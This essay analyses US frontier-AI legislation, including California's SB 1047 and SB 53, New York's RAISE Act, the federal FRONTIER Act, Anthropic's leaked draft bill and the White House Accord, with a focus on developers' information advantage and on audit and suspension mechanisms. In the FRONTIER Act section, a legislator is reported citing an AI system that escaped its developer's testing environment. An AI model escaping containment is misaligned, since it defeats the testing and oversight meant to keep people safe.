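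Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned that software developers could go to jail. They were referring to a clause that required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The penalty could have applied only to someone who lied deliberately, and few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model. The claim spread widely even though legislators could check it by reading the bill.

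OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and companies out of California. Legislators could not check the second claim, because only the companies knew whether they would leave. Former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it when a real bill appeared.

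### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Unlike OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill if he amended it. It mainly argued that safety practices were still a subject of research, so the state should not enforce detailed standards before any harm had occurred. It preferred to hold developers responsible for the results of their safety plans.

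Wiener adopted many of the proposals on 15 August, though not all of them:

- The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices unless they had caused harm or an imminent threat. The state could still ask a court to order a developer to comply.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where the earlier text had asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause it.
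- The perjury clause disappeared.
- Someone who fine-tuned another company's model would become responsible for it only after spending at least $10 million.
- The planned Frontier Model Division gave way to a smaller board.

Anthropic's argument drew on the state of the science, which outside researchers could judge as well as the company could. Many agreed that testing methods were immature but disagreed about whether that justified leaving developers alone or making them prove more before release. Anthropic's influence probably came less from private information than from being the only leading developer to offer conditional support, when Wiener needed evidence that a company could accept the bill.

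The division's advisers could have learned to check what developers told legislators. Anthropic's proposal therefore removed one of the few parts of the bill that would have reduced the companies' information advantage over the long term.

Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain. OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed it, so legislators could find AI companies on either side. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

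### The reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued on technical grounds that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting.

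Experts had disputed the first point for years, and supporting it required no secret company data. But if small models can be dangerous, a legislator could respond by covering more models. The threshold also seems not to have decided Newsom's veto of SB 1047, since a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ operations. His defenders can reply that a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers light duties, and SB 53's duties are much lighter than SB 1047's.

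The political reasons for the veto were easier to see. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had earlier said publicly that the bill could have a chilling effect on the industry. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had asked for a veto or criticised the bill. Wiener's bill had passed both houses by large majorities, but California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades, so companies and investors needed to convince only Newsom.

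### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier AI. The group's report appeared in June 2025, and Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice, was one of its main writers. The report recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report incidents, and it favoured outside assessment and whistleblower protections.

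The working group's use of company information strengthened the case for a law. The group observed in its report that evidence of models helping novices towards biological weapons had grown since the veto, and cited the developers' own published tests. Once the companies had released these previously private results, academics could use them to answer the objection that catastrophic risk was too speculative to regulate.

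Wiener rewrote SB 53 that summer to follow much of the report. The law makes the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it fines a company that doesn't follow its own framework. This requirement suits companies that already have a framework. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. The law resembles what large companies want, according to the former congressional staffer who spoke to Wei and colleagues, but it also stops a developer from quietly abandoning its promises when competition increases.

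OpenAI wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had joined the EU's code or a federal testing agreement. SB 53 contains a much narrower version, which lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reports. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed the bill, but Meta later called it a positive step.

Late in the process, legislators reserved most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which answered the complaint that regulation would crush start-ups. They also removed yearly outside audits, which the July text would have required from 2030. No public record shows who secured the removal of audits, although technology companies had long complained that audits were burdensome. Legislators could have checked part of that complaint by asking auditors what they charge. Wiener also had good reason to remove anything that might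 provoke another veto. The working group had favoured outside assessment, so removing the audits went against the advice of independent experts.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate.

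New York's governors can ask for amendments in return for their signature. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing most of the bill's text with SB 53's, then negotiated a compromise with the sponsors. She signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The compromise removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, cut the top fines by 90 percent, and set the threshold for the main duties at $500 million in revenue, as in California. The sponsors kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53's and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

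No new finding about AI between June and December explains these cuts. If anything, the companies' own tests had by then made the risks look more serious. Hochul argued that two leading technology states should have a common benchmark. That is reasonable, but New York could have used the same reporting forms as California and still kept higher fines. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws just over a week earlier, and industry groups had lobbied for a veto or a rewrite. Veto power decided the result even more clearly than in California, because Hochul got the cuts without having to use it.

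OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed version and called for a federal law. The Leading the Future network later spent millions against Bores.

| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | As in SB 53 |
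| Required disclosure | Safety protocol, with redactions | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much as in SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No duty of care; the state can sue over missing reports, false statements or a broken framework | No duty of care; the state can sue over reporting failures and false statements |
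| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The maximum penalties fell sharply from SB 1047 to SB 53. For a model that cost $200 million to train, SB 1047 allowed a fine of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which its full duties begin and less than half an hour of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

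### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that had failed to stop state bills could ask Congress to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of the idea. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected, as had children's safety groups, and the industry's money and access did not overcome their opposition.

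The White House then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Trump's December 2025 order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained law.

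The companies mainly argue that a patchwork of state laws costs too much to follow. Legislators can't easily check that cost, but they can compare the laws. California and New York now require similar frameworks and reports from the largest developers, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet both states' deadlines. The argument is much stronger for the hundreds of other state AI bills, on subjects such as hiring, insurance and chatbots, than for frontier safety.

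The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) judged that the ban could override three state laws on frontier developers, including Illinois's SB 315. The draft also contained provisions on whistleblowers and would have written the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law.

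Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It became the main AI safety bill before Congress that autumn. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters said that input from researchers and civil society had improved the bill, but he did not name a clause they changed. Erin Houchin, a Republican,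 cited an AI system that had escaped from its developer's testing environment that week.

Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire an independent verification organisation to continuously assess whether its safeguards are good enough.

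The spending test closes a gap in the state laws. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but earns $40 million a year would escape most of SB 53. After three years, it would count as a large developer under the federal bill. An auditor could apply the test using the developer's accounts, which are much easier to check than a claim about what a model can do.

The verification organisations are the bill's most direct response to the companies' information advantage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets them demand access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and requires them to report at least every six months. They send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company can't revise it first. The Commerce Department can license an organisation only after finding that its methods are adequate and that it is independent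 of the AI industry. The department must revoke the licence if, for example, the methods become obsolete. These conditions closely resemble those in SB 813, a 2025 California bill sponsored by the non-profit Fathom, so much of the idea probably came from a policy group outside the large developers.

Several clauses still favour the companies or depend on them:

- The standard for adequate safeguards is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers know most about the benefits and have every reason to estimate them generously.
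- Commerce may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. If better methods let a smaller model become dangerous, only Congress could bring it under the law. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here with more force.
- A licensed organisation is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it committed wilful misconduct. This may persuade cautious evaluators to enter the market, but it also removes a strong incentive to be thorough.
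- Reports to the government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public sees redacted versions, although Commerce can review a redaction that seems too broad.

In return for these duties, the bill stops states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, but it has no three-year limit. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate businesses that use AI. State attorneys general would also gain the power to sue under the federal law.

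The penalties are far higher than state penalties because they apply to each day of a violation. A developer that broke a reporting duty for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Ignoring an emergency order could cost $10 million a day.

### Anthropic's draft

Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own bill among lawmakers, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The draft would also require outside evaluation, and it would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Both proposals define catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but they differ on who may evaluate a model and who can stop it.

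| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them after judging their methods and independence | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Payment | The developer hires them, under federal rules on conflicts of interest | The developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Standards | Commerce writes them and reviews those for safety frameworks every year | Commerce has no power to set them |
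| Warning of imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Blocking a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, which a court can review later | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| State action on catastrophic risk | States lose power over disclosure, audits and incident reports | States lose the same powers, and their legislatures and courts cannot suspend a model |

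*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who argued that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Developers would pay evaluators under either bill, so the objection depends on whether evaluators are licensed. Without licensing, a developer can hire the most lenient firm on the register, whereas a licensed firm risks losing its business if Commerce finds its work inadequate. That safeguard requires Commerce to have staff who can judge the work.

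The rules for blocking a model are harsher on the government. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to weigh how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

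The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model at once if the danger left no time for notice. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 more, and the order would lapse after 45 days unless the Secretary issued a final one. A mistaken suspension would hurt the company during those weeks. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would presumably stay in use while Commerce argued its case, so the public would be at risk if the model was dangerous. The company opposing the order would also hold most of the evidence.

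Anthropic had a reason to distrust the simpler procedure. Hashim writes that the executive branch had already targeted the company capriciously, and a Secretary who can suspend a model by written order can also punish a developer that has annoyed the President. The FRONTIER Act would provide some protection by forbidding any federal official, including the President, from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, and by letting courts overturn an arbitrary final order. But the Secretary, who serves the President, would make the decision and could ignore the department's AI security chief. The dispute is about how far to trust a government, which Anthropic's test results can't settle.

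Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, criticised the draft as too rigid, arguing that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should create federal rules that can change as AI does. Hashim conceded that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic knows a great deal about both subjects from its own work, so its expertise seems to have helped most where its commercial interest conflicted least with regulation.

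Anthropic first defended the text. A spokesperson called its contents ["sensible policies we believe Congress should act on"], TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports. The spokesperson also said they came from a framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

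Critics won that concession with legal analysis that any lawyer could have done from the text. They could not do that analysis while the draft was passing privately between Anthropic and congressional offices, so publication mattered as much as expertise. An office that receives a company's draft could get the same benefit without a leak by showing the draft to a lawyer on the other side.

### Congress and the White House Accord

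Neither text was close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that members had no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still awaiting action by the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

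On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of an alternative, bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' victory to make a federal standard possible without ending the patchwork of state laws.

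The White House chose voluntary commitments, and on 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Some of these companies had opposed compulsory audits in California two years earlier. A voluntary audit leaves them more control, because a company that dislikes the terms can leave without breaking a law.

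The task force's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline for companies to hire auditors, so they will choose their auditors before anyone outside the companies has settled what the auditors should check.
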